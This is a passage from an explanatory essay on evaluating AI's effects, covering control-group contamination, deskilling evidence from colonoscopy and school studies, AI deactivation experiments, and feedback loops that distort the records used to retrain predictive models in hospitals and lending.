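times as many pupils. For classes of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, that is 3.4 times as many, whereas a control group in which 30% use AI requires only about twice as many. If the main problem is individuals who open a chatbot, and researchers can count them, it may be cheaper to tolerate the contamination than to randomise classes. If pupils mainly pass AI material around, randomising classes is worth the cost.

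For models that change during a study, the guidelines recommend fixing the version in advance. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees wanted AI companies to guarantee access to a fixed version until a study ends. Hong and colleagues instead gave the whole treated arm new models as they came out, including one in the trial's final week, to keep the trial realistic. Their result therefore applies to that summer's best models as a group rather than to any single model.

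The guidelines also include a template sentence for reporting results, with blanks for the population, the kind of AI access, the effect, the period and the counterfactual. In that format, the result of METR's 2025 trial is that among 16 experienced programmers working on their own projects between February and June 2025, permission to use AI increased task time by 19% compared with working with search engines and ordinary autocompletion. Newspaper headlines about AI slowing programmers down omitted most of these details.

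Under the guidelines, new claims about AI's effects should have a p-value below 0.005, instead of the usual 0.05. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no effect. METR's confidence interval implies a p-value of about 0.03, so its evidence of a slowdown would count as suggestive. The guidelines have not yet been tested in practice, as they acknowledge, and a trial that follows all of them could be too expensive for many teams.

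*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a separate standard for what AI companies publish about dangerous capabilities. It covers benchmark results in chemistry and biology and gives only preliminary guidance on uplift studies, but its main requirements would also suit trials. Reports should include the exact model version, which safeguards were active, and how the evaluators recruited the people who provided the human baseline. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees complained that companies often don't even report whether participants had a day or a week.

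### Whose alternative is it?

The control group in Hong and colleagues' trial had no AI summaries, email or friends to message. Hardly anyone faces a new task under those conditions, so a fair objection is that the comparison doesn't reflect the choice people actually have. A person who can't use the newest model will use last year's, or ask someone who knows. If AI mainly replaces a knowledgeable friend, a trial that keeps friends out of both arms will overstate what AI adds in ordinary life.

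How much it matters that the control group uses AI depends on the decision. Suppose 20% of people succeed at a task without AI, 30% with the AI tools that anyone can already get, and 34% with a new model. A company deciding whether to release the new model needs the 4-point difference between the last two groups, and would greatly overestimate the model's effect if it used the 14-point difference from the group without AI. A government that wants to know how much easier AI as a whole has made the task needs the 14-point difference. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* notes that many companies' danger thresholds refer to increases in human ability without specifying whether people in the baseline have AI, so it is unclear which difference should count.

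A sealed control group is the realistic comparison for people who already work under conditions close to it, such as in exam halls or at secure sites that ban outside software. For everybody else, a trial can add a third arm whose participants use whatever AI they normally use. Fewer people would refuse to join that arm and it would need no firewall, but the differences would be smaller. Detecting a difference of 4 points instead of 14 takes more than twelve times as many people.

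The third arm would also change every year as everyday AI improves, whereas a sealed arm's tools can stay much the same even if its members' unaided skills change.

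## People whose skills have changed, and experiments that take AI away

A trial can keep its control group from using AI and still not show how people worked before AI. A doctor who has used AI for three years can follow the trial's rules perfectly and work without it. But that doctor may be out of practice, or used to letting the software look first, and a doctor who never had the software would have neither problem.

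To separate the two influences, let Y(a, h) be a person's outcome, where a is 1 if they have AI now and h is 1 if they have used it regularly in the past. Here h describes the person's own history, unlike p in Y(0, p), which describes the people around them.

| | Never used AI before | Used AI regularly before |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI now | Y(0, 0) | Y(0, 1) |
| With AI now | Y(1, 0) | Y(1, 1) |

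The whole change since AI arrived then splits into an access effect and a history effect:

Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0) = [Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 1)] + [Y(0, 1) − Y(0, 0)]

The access effect, in the first bracket, is what having AI today does for people who are used to it. The history effect, in the second, is how past use has changed their unaided work. A trial among current users estimates only the access effect, even if everybody complies. It therefore overstates what AI has added if past use has made people worse on their own, and understates it if they have learned something from AI.

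### Three detection rates from Poland

The best-known attempt to measure a history effect comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

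At the end of 2021, four Polish clinics introduced software that marks suspected growths on the screen during colonoscopies, as part of a trial that switched it on for some days and off for others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared the three months before the software was introduced with the three months after, excluding each clinic's first 100 examinations after the introduction. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

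| Situation | Notation | Examinations | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | Y(0, 0) | 795 | 28.4% |
| After it arrived, on days with it off | Y(0, 1) | 648 | 22.4% |
| After it arrived, on days with it on | Y(1, 1) | 734 | 25.3% |

Whether the AI helped depends on which unaided rate one uses. With the AI on, the doctors found adenomas in about three more patients per hundred than they did without it in the same months, but in about three fewer than they did before it arrived. A hospital whose doctors already use AI needs the first comparison to decide whether to leave it on tomorrow, while a hospital that has never had it needs the second.

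Neither three-point difference is statistically significant, since each has a margin of error of about 4.5 points. The six-point fall in unaided detection is the clear result, with a confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points.

The fall could also change how we read older trials. Budzyń and colleagues cite a combined analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised detection by 8.1 points. If using AI on other days had lowered the unaided rate of the doctors in those trials by six points, AI would have raised detection only about two points above its level before AI. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, objects that this reading is hard to support without checking, for each trial, whether the doctors who worked unaided had used AI before.

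### What else changed that winter

The comparison between days with and without AI was randomised, but the six-point fall comes from comparing one season with the next, and other things changed besides AI. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Poland had suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the clinics used the spare capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, who studies AI in medicine, suggests that a heavier workload could have left the doctors hurried or tired.

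The later patients were also slightly younger, which lowers the expected detection rate, but more of them were men, which raises it. After adjusting for age and sex, Budzyń and colleagues still found that the odds of detecting an adenoma were 31% lower than before. The clinics had not recorded the reason for the examination for 37% of patients, or how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, so the researchers could not adjust for these.

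Detection fell most at the clinics where it had been highest. At one clinic, it fell by 12 percentage points from 39.7%. The best doctors may have had the most skill to lose, but Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that the pattern could also be regression to the mean, in which an unusually high rate in autumn is followed by a more typical one in winter. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) lists seasonal variation as another possible explanation.

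A comparison group of similar clinics that did not get AI that winter would have helped with most of these problems. If unaided detection at those clinics had dropped by four points over the same months, only two points of the six-point drop could be attributed to AI.

Osmani also doubts that doctors with an average of almost 28 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits instead. A habit may be easier to correct than a lost skill, but the distinction matters less for the baseline, because in either case the doctors' unaided work in 2022 no longer showed how they had worked in 2021.

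Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer a more favourable explanation in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They argue that doctors who can rely on AI to spot growths may shift their attention to other parts of the job, such as exposing hidden stretches of the bowel wall. They recommend that hospitals record performance with and without AI separately and schedule regular practice without it. Such records would track Y(0, 1), but a hospital that starts them after introducing AI has already missed Y(0, 0). Budzyń and two of the other researchers described their study in a published reply as a source of hypotheses rather than a definitive answer.

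The original article calls for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor works with AI in one period and without it in another. These would control for season and workload, but doctors who use AI in the first period carry that experience into the second. The trials can therefore measure Y(0, 0), the outcome with neither past nor current AI use, only in the first period, among doctors who start without AI and have never used it before.

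### Norway and Japan

The closest thing to a replication is a Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026). Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The table gives the share of examinations in which the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

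| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it, and neither group's unaided work changed significantly afterwards. For the experienced doctors, the data are consistent with anything from a fall of about five points to a rise of about two. A loss as large as the one found in Poland therefore seems unlikely, but a smaller one is possible.

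The trial did not repeat the Polish conditions, though. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI by the last phase, whereas the Polish doctors alternated between days with and without it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill might fade once the AI is gone. AI also gave the experienced Norwegians no measurable help, so they had little reason to rely on it. The measure also excluded growths under 5 millimetres, which include many of the extra ones this kind of software finds.

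The inexperienced doctors' first and last phases were on average 17 months apart. People who are still learning normally improve over that much time, and their improvement could hide any harm from AI.

A Japanese hospital came closer to the Polish conditions by putting AI in half of its examination rooms for three years, with the same doctors working in both kinds of room. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, analysed 4,712 patients and found no decline in unaided detection. Doctors who started with high detection rates got even better at working without AI. In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), the team accepts that AI's direct effect is difficult to separate from skills the doctors picked up by using it, because they all worked both with and without AI. The doctors could also have improved through ordinary experience over the three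 years.

One study found a loss and two did not, so the review *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* (2026) is right to call the evidence inconsistent. The six-point loss is a reason to measure unaided performance before installing AI, but it is not well enough established to subtract from the results of other trials.

All three studies compare doctors with their own past. Comparing hospitals that have AI with hospitals that do not would avoid this. *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* (GI & Hepatology News) describes a study of US veterans' hospitals that found that colonoscopy quality was higher with AI available. When the doctors without AI have never had it, such a comparison captures the access effect and the history effect together. But the hospitals may differ in other ways, and fewer doctors remain who have never used AI.

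### Pupils who lost AI at the exam

A history effect is much easier to measure if researchers assign the history at random. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, did this with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. In each of four 90-minute maths sessions, a teacher explained a topic, the pupils practised, and then they all took an exam without laptops, books or notes (Dolan, 2026, *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*).

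During practice, one group had only textbooks and notes. A second had GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT. A third had GPT Tutor, which had the correct solutions and instructions from teachers to give hints instead of answers.

| Group | Practice score compared with textbook group | Exam score compared with textbook group |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | about the same |

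Nobody had AI in the exam, so the last column compares Y(0, 1) with Y(0, 0). Workload, season and changes in the intake cannot explain the 17%, because the groups sat the same exam at the same time. Most pupils with GPT Base had simply asked it for the answers, which were right only about half the time. They still believed they had learned as much as the others.

If the school had given GPT Base to everybody, it would have had no textbook group to show that the exam scores were low. For example, pupils might have scored 74 in practice with GPT Base and 41.5 in the exam, when they would have scored 50 on both with textbooks. If the two tests were equally hard, the school would have concluded that AI had raised scores by 32.5 points, when it had raised the practice score by only 24. The other 8.5 points come from pupils learning less and so scoring lower in the exam.

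The GPT Tutor experiment shows that "used AI before" is too crude a description of somebody's history, because two versions of the same chatbot had different effects on unaided work. The loss it tested also differed from the one in Poland, since these pupils failed to learn something new, whereas the doctors may have lost something they had known for decades. The results of one practice session are also weak evidence of what happens over a year.

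Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, followed pupils for longer. They had 30 months of school records for 26,811 pupils in a Chinese county and asked when each had first used generative AI. They used difference-in-differences, comparing the change over time among pupils who had taken up AI with the change among pupils who never did.

Within six months of starting to use AI, pupils' homework scores rose by 18% and they spent 45 minutes on an assignment instead of 64, but their scores in monthly closed-book exams fell by 20%. Over about two years, scores in the entrance exams for high school and university fell by 24% and 18%. Strömberg and colleagues conclude that short experiments underestimate the harm. About four-fifths of the AI users finished their homework suspiciously fast, and they accounted for most of the drop in exam scores. Scores fell little among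 AI users who spent as long on homework as non-users.

Unlike Bastani and colleagues, Strömberg and colleagues had to rely for comparison on pupils who chose to go without AI. By June 2025 around 80% of pupils used it, leaving roughly 5,000 who did not. The method assumes that, without AI, users' scores would have moved in parallel with non-users' scores. That would be wrong if, for example, pupils tended to start using AI just as they lost interest in school, since their marks would have dropped anyway. Some non-users may also have copied homework that a classmate got from a chatbot, which would make the measured loss too small. Both problems are likely to get worse as fewer pupils go without AI.

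### Human scores as a yardstick for AI

The same drift affects claims that an AI system performs better than people, because those claims depend on how well the people score. Suppose specialists working unaided scored 80% on a diagnostic test in 2021, and similar specialists score 72% in 2026 after years of working with AI. A model that scores 75% is worse than the first group and better than the second. Journalists would report that AI had overtaken doctors, although the model might be no better than one that scored below them in 2021.

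Contamination can push a human score the other way. If some of the specialists secretly consult a chatbot, their score may rise, and their pattern of right and wrong answers will move closer to the chatbot's. The two errors could cancel out, leaving a plausible score that describes neither unaided nor assisted people.

Few readers could tell from published studies whether either has happened. *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (Wei, Paskov and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 115 studies that measured human performance for comparison with AI, and concluded that their methods were neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented. Human scores would be more useful if studies also reported the date, the tools participants were allowed to use, and how much participants normally relied on AI.

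*Cyborg evals* argues that the drift has already happened in software. But its jump from 8 to 20 hours for the same task is hypothetical, and how much the drift matters depends on how much programmers have actually slowed down. If they had slowed down by only 10%, the 8 hours would become 8.8, a small error compared with the other uncertainties in METR's ratings of AI models.

The essay's evidence is METR's finding that many programmers held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. This shows that they were reluctant to work without AI, but not that they were slow at it. Ten programmers took part in both of METR's trials, but they worked on different tasks each time, so their unaided times do not settle the question either.

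Researchers could test this directly by taking tasks that were timed before programmers had AI assistants and giving them to equally experienced programmers today, without AI. If today's programmers took longer, lost practice could be the reason, but they might also be less familiar with older software. Programmers untouched by AI would be a poor comparison group even if researchers could find enough of them, because, as the essay points out, they no longer resemble the people who do most of the work.

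### Comparing people with successive models

*Cyborg evals* instead recommends comparing people who use the current model with people who use the next one, as METR's pilot did with Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Fable 5. This avoids the problem, because a decline in everybody's unaided skills doesn't matter so long as random assignment spreads it evenly between the groups.

Adding up a series of these comparisons gives the total effect of AI only if people do as well with each model when it is old as when it was new. The next table uses invented times for one task to show what happens if they don't.

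| Year | Time with the older tool | Time with the newer tool | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 10 hours (no AI) | 8 hours (model A) | 2 hours |
| 2025 | 9 hours (model A) | 6 hours (model B) | 3 hours |
| 2026 | 7 hours (model B) | 4 hours (model C) | 3 hours |

The savings add up to eight hours, but the time for the task fell by only six, from ten hours to four. The extra two hours appear because people became slower with the same model from one year to the next, needing nine hours with model A instead of eight and seven with model B instead of six. The trials counted making up that lost time as new savings. If people instead got better at using each model over time, the sum would be too small.

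A series that begins in 2025 is worse, because it shows that model C is three hours faster than model B, and B three hours faster than A, but not how long the task takes without AI. The last two rows would be the same whether an unaided person in 2026 needed 11 hours or 20. Repeating even one comparison with unaided people every few years would show how long they need, though only with the skills they have by then.

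The essay also suggests comparing a person using the current model with the next model working alone. This comparison has already been made in chess. According to the essay, computers were stronger than the best players by 2005, but a person working with a computer could still beat a computer alone; by 2017, the person no longer added anything. This kind of test needs no AI-free baseline because it measures what people add to AI.

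### Paying people to stop

The remaining option is to take AI away from people who already use it. In a deactivation experiment, researchers pay or require randomly chosen users to stop using a technology for a time. Economists have run several on social media. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran one on AI assistants with 625 American ChatGPT users, reported in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. They argue that such experiments will become more necessary as fewer people remain who have never used AI.

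The researchers assigned 306 people to give up AI assistants for fourteen days and a control group of 319 to give them up for one day. The one-day break made the two groups' experiences more alike, which was meant to discourage people from giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted and to keep dropout similar. A browser extension blocked 36 addresses of AI services and checked each person's list of recent ChatGPT conversations, including those on their phone.

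The participants mostly used ChatGPT for practical things, and only about 3% of the conversations the team collected were about relationships or personal reflection. But two weeks without AI reduced loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations compared with the control group (p = 0.03). This small effect would move a typical person from the middle of the group to about the 46th percentile for loneliness. People in the fourteen-day group also met others in person more often and felt better supported. Their mood, general well-being and working hours did not change significantly.

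Some of them said they had asked relatives or colleagues the questions they would otherwise have asked a chatbot. But only 7.7% of their comments mentioned this, and 42% reported little or no change in their social lives. The effect on loneliness was larger among people with older ChatGPT accounts, but did not depend on how many minutes a day they used ChatGPT.

Two weeks after the experiment, the fourteen-day group was still less lonely, by 0.16 standard deviations. Everyone was free to use AI again by then, so this looks like a lasting effect of having stopped. But the group also reported using AI less than the control group did. ChatGPT records, which about half of the original participants shared, showed no significant difference in use.

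### Who complied and who stayed

Of the people who finished the experiment, 81% of the fourteen-day group and 92% of the control group kept to their assignment. The 81% is impressive for two weeks, particularly since a single message counted as a violation. But the extension could not detect all use. For example, the researchers would learn that somebody had used a different chatbot on their phone only if that person told them. Undetected use would make the measured effect of abstaining too small.

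Dropout is a bigger worry. In the fourteen-day group, 86% completed the final survey, compared with 74% of the control group. The fourteen-day group stood to earn an $80 bonus for complying, while the control group's bonus was $5.71, which may explain why more of the fourteen-day group finished despite having the harder task.

Unequal dropout can create a difference between the groups or hide one. If the fourteen-day group had dropped out at the control group's rate, about 36 of its 263 finishers would be missing. If loneliness scores follow a bell curve and those 36 were the least lonely people in the group, leaving them out would raise the group's average loneliness by about 0.25 standard deviations, more than twice the measured effect. If they were the loneliest, leaving them out would increase the effect by the same amount.

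Both cases are extreme, and knowing everyone's loneliness at the start narrows the range. Zhao and colleagues also gave more weight to finishers who resembled the people who had left, and got similar results. This weighting corrects for differences they had recorded, such as age or earlier AI use, but not for anything that happened during the two weeks, such as lonely people in the control group losing interest in the surveys. Because the effect is so small and the p-value is 0.03, the experiment needs to be repeated with equal payments.

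The participants were also unusual. The researchers screened 7,900 ChatGPT users and admitted only those who had used it for at least 15 minutes a day for at least a month and would give up AI for $40 a week. Someone whose job depends on AI would turn that down. The technical workers METR surveyed, for example, put a far higher price on a month without it. So the experiment covers people who use AI every day but would give it up for fairly little money.

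### Why removal is not adoption in reverse

A deactivation experiment compares people who have given up AI, Y(0, 1), with people who still use it, Y(1, 1). The effect of having taken up AI is the difference between Y(1, 1) and Y(0, 0), the outcome if people had never used it. The two effects are equal and opposite only if past use has not changed how people manage without AI. So if giving up AI makes people less lonely, this doesn't show that taking it up made them lonelier by the same amount.

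Taken at face value, the Polish figures show how badly the inference can fail. Introducing AI lowered adenoma detection from 28.4% to 25.3%, and switching it off lowered detection further, to 22.4%. A deactivation experiment at those clinics would have measured only the second drop, and would therefore have found that AI helps doctors find adenomas.

The results also depend on how long people abstain. In the first days, they miss their usual tools and have to find other ways of doing things. Over months they may recover old skills, as the Norwegian doctors perhaps did, or find new routines. Fourteen days is enough to measure the disruption and some of the adjustment, but probably not enough to show how people would live without AI permanently.

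When a participant gives up ChatGPT, the people around them keep using it. Colleagues still write their emails with it, and friends still ask it for recipes instead of phoning. If everybody stopped at once, more people would ask for advice and more would be used to giving it, so the effect on social life could be larger than the one Zhao and colleagues measured. It could also be smaller, if part of the benefit came from being the only person in the room who was not looking something up.

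The researchers also could not conceal who had given up AI. People who go two weeks without it may report feeling more connected to others because they expect to. The one-day control group reduces this problem only a little, because participants know whether they gave up AI for one day or two weeks.

### Bans and outages

When a government bans a service or the service breaks down, people lose AI without volunteering for it, and so do many of those around them. In an early case, Italy's data protection authority took action against ChatGPT at the end of March 2023, and OpenAI blocked it there for about four weeks. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared programmers in Italy with programmers in other European countries. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered.

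Use of tools for getting around internet blocks rose at the same time, so the recovery does not mean that the programmers had learned to manage without AI. ChatGPT was only four months old, so few people had had time to lose skills to it, and the unaided work of Italian programmers that April was probably close to Y(0, 0). A ban in 2026 would reveal Y(0, 1) instead, and we could not tell from the two results whether AI had become more useful or people had become more dependent on it.

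Outages happen more often and nobody can prepare for them. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2024), in *Does Generative AI Facilitate Investor Trading?*, found that trading volume was lower while ChatGPT was down. This is good evidence that some investors were using it, but a poor measure of what they would do without it. An investor who loses a chatbot for two hours can wait and trade in the afternoon, so the drop in trading looks larger than it would over a week.

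Switching to another service has the opposite effect. Suppose a fifth of a firm's programmers use a service that fails, and half of them move to a competitor's within minutes. If the rest get 10% less done, the firm's output falls by only 1%, which ordinary daily variation would easily hide. A longer outage would make it harder to put work off but also give more people time to switch.

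## Decision records that the AI system has already changed

When a hospital or bank uses a predictive model, it records outcomes that the model helped bring about. Developers later use those records to evaluate the model and train its replacement. An outage shows how people manage without the software, but only for a few hours.

Suppose a model correctly predicts that a certain type of patient has a 40% risk of kidney failure without treatment. Doctors treat all of these patients, which halves their risk, so the records show that 20% had kidney failure. Compared with these records, the model appears to overestimate the risk. A new model trained on the records will predict a 20% risk for these patients. If doctors treat only patients with a predicted risk above 30%, they will stop treating this group, and its rate of kidney failure will rise back to 40%.

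The AI-free baseline here is the 40% risk that patients would face if doctors worked without the model. The hospital could observe this risk before installing the model, but the figure goes out of date as patients and treatments change, so keeping the old model is not always safe. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports that a hospital temporarily disabled its sepsis alerts during the first wave of COVID-19 because the pattern of alerts had changed.

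Feedback can also make a prediction look more accurate than it was. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that reserves ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body, for patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. The hospital's model gives patients with severe lung failure and a past stem-cell transplant a 9% chance, so they don't get ECMO, and they die. The next model, trained on those deaths, predicts a 0% survival rate for such patients. If ECMO has improved, the hospital won't find out, because it no longer tries ECMO on these patients.

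### Changed outcomes and missing ones

In both hospitals, every patient has an outcome on record, even if the model influenced it. A bank that refuses a loan never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it. This is the selective labels problem, in which one of the possible decisions prevents anyone from seeing the outcome. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) gives hiring as another example, since an employer sees how well applicants do the job only if it hires them.

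The two problems often occur together. A bank that considers an applicant risky may refuse the loan, which leaves the outcome missing, or charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. A video site never learns whether someone would have enjoyed a film it didn't show them, and the films it does show may change their taste.

Medical records have missing outcomes too. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) tests a prediction model on real intensive-care data in which an outcome such as raised troponin, a sign of heart damage, is recorded only if a clinician ordered the blood test. Clinicians presumably order it more often for patients they are worried about, so the tested patients poorly represent the rest.

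How much the missing outcomes matter depends on what else the bank knows. Suppose it accepts 700 of 1,000 applicants and 35 of them default. If it knows nothing about the 300 it refused, the default rate among all applicants could be from 3.5% to 33.5%. If it has good reason to think that between 5% and 40% of those 300 would have defaulted, the range narrows to between 5% and 15.5%.

Refused applicants may not have behaved like accepted ones with similar records. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) points out that a human decision-maker, such as a judge, may know things that never enter the data. A judge may detain only one of two defendants with identical files because of something that happened in court. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) studies records from several decision-makers. If a lenient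 judge and a strict one get similar cases, the lenient judge's records include outcomes for some defendants whom the strict one would have detained. No judge's records include outcomes for defendants whom every judge would detain.

Retraining on accepted applicants alone can make a bad model worse. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, prove this using an example of a lender whose applicants would all repay, but whose model rejects the 90% who have a certain trait. The retrained model would stop using the trait if the lender could see everyone's outcome, but the lender sees outcomes only for the other 10%, so the retrained model relies on the trait as heavily as its design allows. This happens even though the predictions have no effect on whether people repay.

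Their remedy is to keep the rejected applicants in the training data and assume that each one's probability of repayment is near the unfavourable end of a plausible range. In lending experiments, this worked almost as well as retraining with every outcome known. But someone has to supply the range, and a range from 0% to 100% always contains the true probability but is nearly useless. Narrowing it requires knowledge that a bank may not have about people it has never lent to.

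### Where retraining settles

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave the feedback between predictions and outcomes its usual mathematical form. A prediction is performative if acting on it changes what it predicts. Each model θ therefore produces its own data, D(θ), once people start using it. Developers can aim for either of two kinds of model:

- A stable model has the lowest error of all models on the data that it produces itself, so retraining gives the same model again.
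- An optimal model has the lowest error when every model is judged on the data that it would produce.

Repeated retraining may never produce a stable prediction. In the kidney example, doctors treat patients whose predicted risk is above 30%, so the prediction alternates between 40% and 20% indefinitely. It does settle if doctors respond more gradually. Suppose they treat all of these patients when the predicted risk is 40%, half when it is 20%, and proportionate shares in between. Each retrained prediction then equals 40% minus half the previous prediction, which gives 40%, 20%, 30%, 25%, 27.5% and so on, towards 26.7%. At that point doctors treat two-thirds of the patients and 26.7% have kidney failure, as predicted.

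Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges on a single stable model if the measure of error is well-behaved and the data don't respond too strongly to changes in the model. In the gradual example, each round of retraining halves the distance from 26.7%. The sharp 30% rule breaks the second condition, because moving a score from 29% to 31% changes the treatment of a whole group.

A stable model need not be optimal. One of their examples is a coin whose chance of heads depends on the prediction. Suppose that chance is 70% plus a quarter of the amount by which the prediction exceeds 50%. The stable prediction is 76.7%, because the coin then lands heads 76.7% of the time. A prediction of 90% is ten points too high, since the coin then lands heads 80% of the time, but its average squared error is lower (0.170 instead of 0.179) because it makes the coin more predictable.

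A developer can't find the 90% prediction by retraining on data from the stable model, because those data show heads 76.7% of the time, and on them 90% is wrong. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes a stable predictor as one whose optimality "cannot be refuted" by the data it induces. *From Fairness to Infinity* (2024) notes that optimality is a counterfactual claim, because it compares a model with what would have happened under other models. To make that comparison, someone has to try the other models or know how people would respond to them.

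Perdomo and colleagues also proved that the stable and optimal models are close together when the feedback is weak, so the difference matters little in that case. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs a case with stronger feedback in which retraining converges on the model with the highest error on the data that its own use produces.

A model that is optimal in this sense predicts well but may still not be good for patients. The stable score of 26.7% is accurate, but a third of the patients go without a treatment that would halve their risk. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, object to stability for this reason. They imagine a patient whose risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with it. A stable score might be 30%, which would lead doctors to choose a milder treatment than the patient's untreated risk calls for. The researchers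 would prefer a score that estimates the untreated risk.

### Several models in one hospital

*Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care* (Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, 2023) simulated what would happen to patient records if doctors acted on a model's predictions, which gives an idea of how quickly the damage can appear. The simulation used records of 130,000 critical-care admissions from two health systems, and the models predicted death or acute kidney injury in the first five days of intensive care.

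In one scenario, a hospital used a model that predicted deaths and then retrained it once. HealthDay's *No Universally Effective Model Updating Approach Available in ICU Setting* reports that the model lost 9% to 39% of its specificity, the share of survivors it correctly leaves unflagged. The researchers held its sensitivity, the share of deaths it predicts, at 90%.

Staff on the ward would easily notice a loss of that size. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients would die without help, and retraining cuts the model's specificity by a quarter, from 80% to 60%. The model still flags 90 of the 100, but its false alarms among the other 900 patients double from 180 to 360. The share of alarms that are correct falls from one in three to one in five.

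In another scenario, the hospital introduced a kidney model and later built its first mortality model from records made while the kidney model was in use, without retraining either one. The mortality model's specificity was 8% to 15% lower than it would otherwise have been. Some patients had test results that usually precede death but survived because the kidney model's alerts led to treatment, so the mortality model learned to underestimate the danger of such results.

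In a third scenario, both models ran at the same time, so a doctor who acted on one model's alert could change the outcome the other was meant to predict. Developers who want clean training data therefore need to know about every model in use, including those from other suppliers. The numbers depend on how often the simulated doctors acted on an alert and how well the treatment worked. In a hospital where doctors ignore most alerts, the records would change much less.

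### A national risk score

Evidence from deployed systems is harder to interpret, because nobody can see the records that would exist without them. One of the clearest cases is in Scotland, where the health service uses a score called SPARRA to estimate people's risk of an emergency hospital admission in the next twelve months. Since about 2012, family doctors have been able to see scores from version 3, which covers nearly the whole population, and to help patients with high scores before they need hospital care.

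In *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission*, Liley, Bohner and colleagues (2024) built version 4 of the tool from the records of about 4.8 million residents between 2013 and 2018, when version 3 was already in use. If doctors gave closer follow-up to patients whose condition led to high version 3 scores, that condition might no longer look dangerous in these records. Replacing version 3 with version 4 could then take the extra care away from the patients it had helped.

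Liley and colleagues do not measure how much version 3 changed the records, and their accuracy tests can't show it. About 4,000 more people were later admitted from version 4's 50,000 highest-ranked people than from version 3's. Most of this improvement may be real, since version 4 uses better methods and more detailed data. But if doctors helped people with high version 3 scores avoid admission, those people would count as version 3's mistakes, and some of version 4's advantage would come from the feedback.

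They suggest showing doctors whichever of the two scores is higher. In the kidney example, the old model's 40% would override the new model's 20%, and doctors would keep treating. This is easy to introduce but makes the scores slightly less accurate overall. A patient whose risk really has fallen, perhaps because of a new drug, also keeps the old high score.

Leaving a model unchanged is also sometimes reasonable. Liley and colleagues trained a model on data up to 2014 and found that it was no less accurate in 2017, as long as it received each patient's latest information.

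### Why accuracy is a poor guide

Hospitals often monitor a model by checking whether its predictions still match outcomes. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows that a harmful model can pass this check. In its hypothetical example, a clinic used to give radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer, and now reserves it for patients with the best predicted survival. Those patients have slow-growing tumours, but fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the clinic now withholds it from the patients who would benefit more.

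Suppose six-month survival used to be 70% for patients with slow tumours and 50% for those with fast ones, and that radiotherapy makes no difference in the slow group but adds 20 percentage points in the fast group. Under the new policy, survival stays at 70% in the slow group but falls to 30% in the fast group. The model now separates survivors from non-survivors better than before, because the clinic is withholding radiotherapy from the patients it would have helped.

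They also prove that a model is useless for making decisions if its predicted risks match the observed rates both before and after doctors start using it. If the predicted 40% was right before and is still right afterwards, the treatment the model prompted has not changed the outcome. Their proofs cover a simple setting, in which doctors used to treat either everybody or nobody and the model adds a single yes-or-no feature. But the basic point applies more widely, since a model that helps doctors prevent something should predict more of it than happens.

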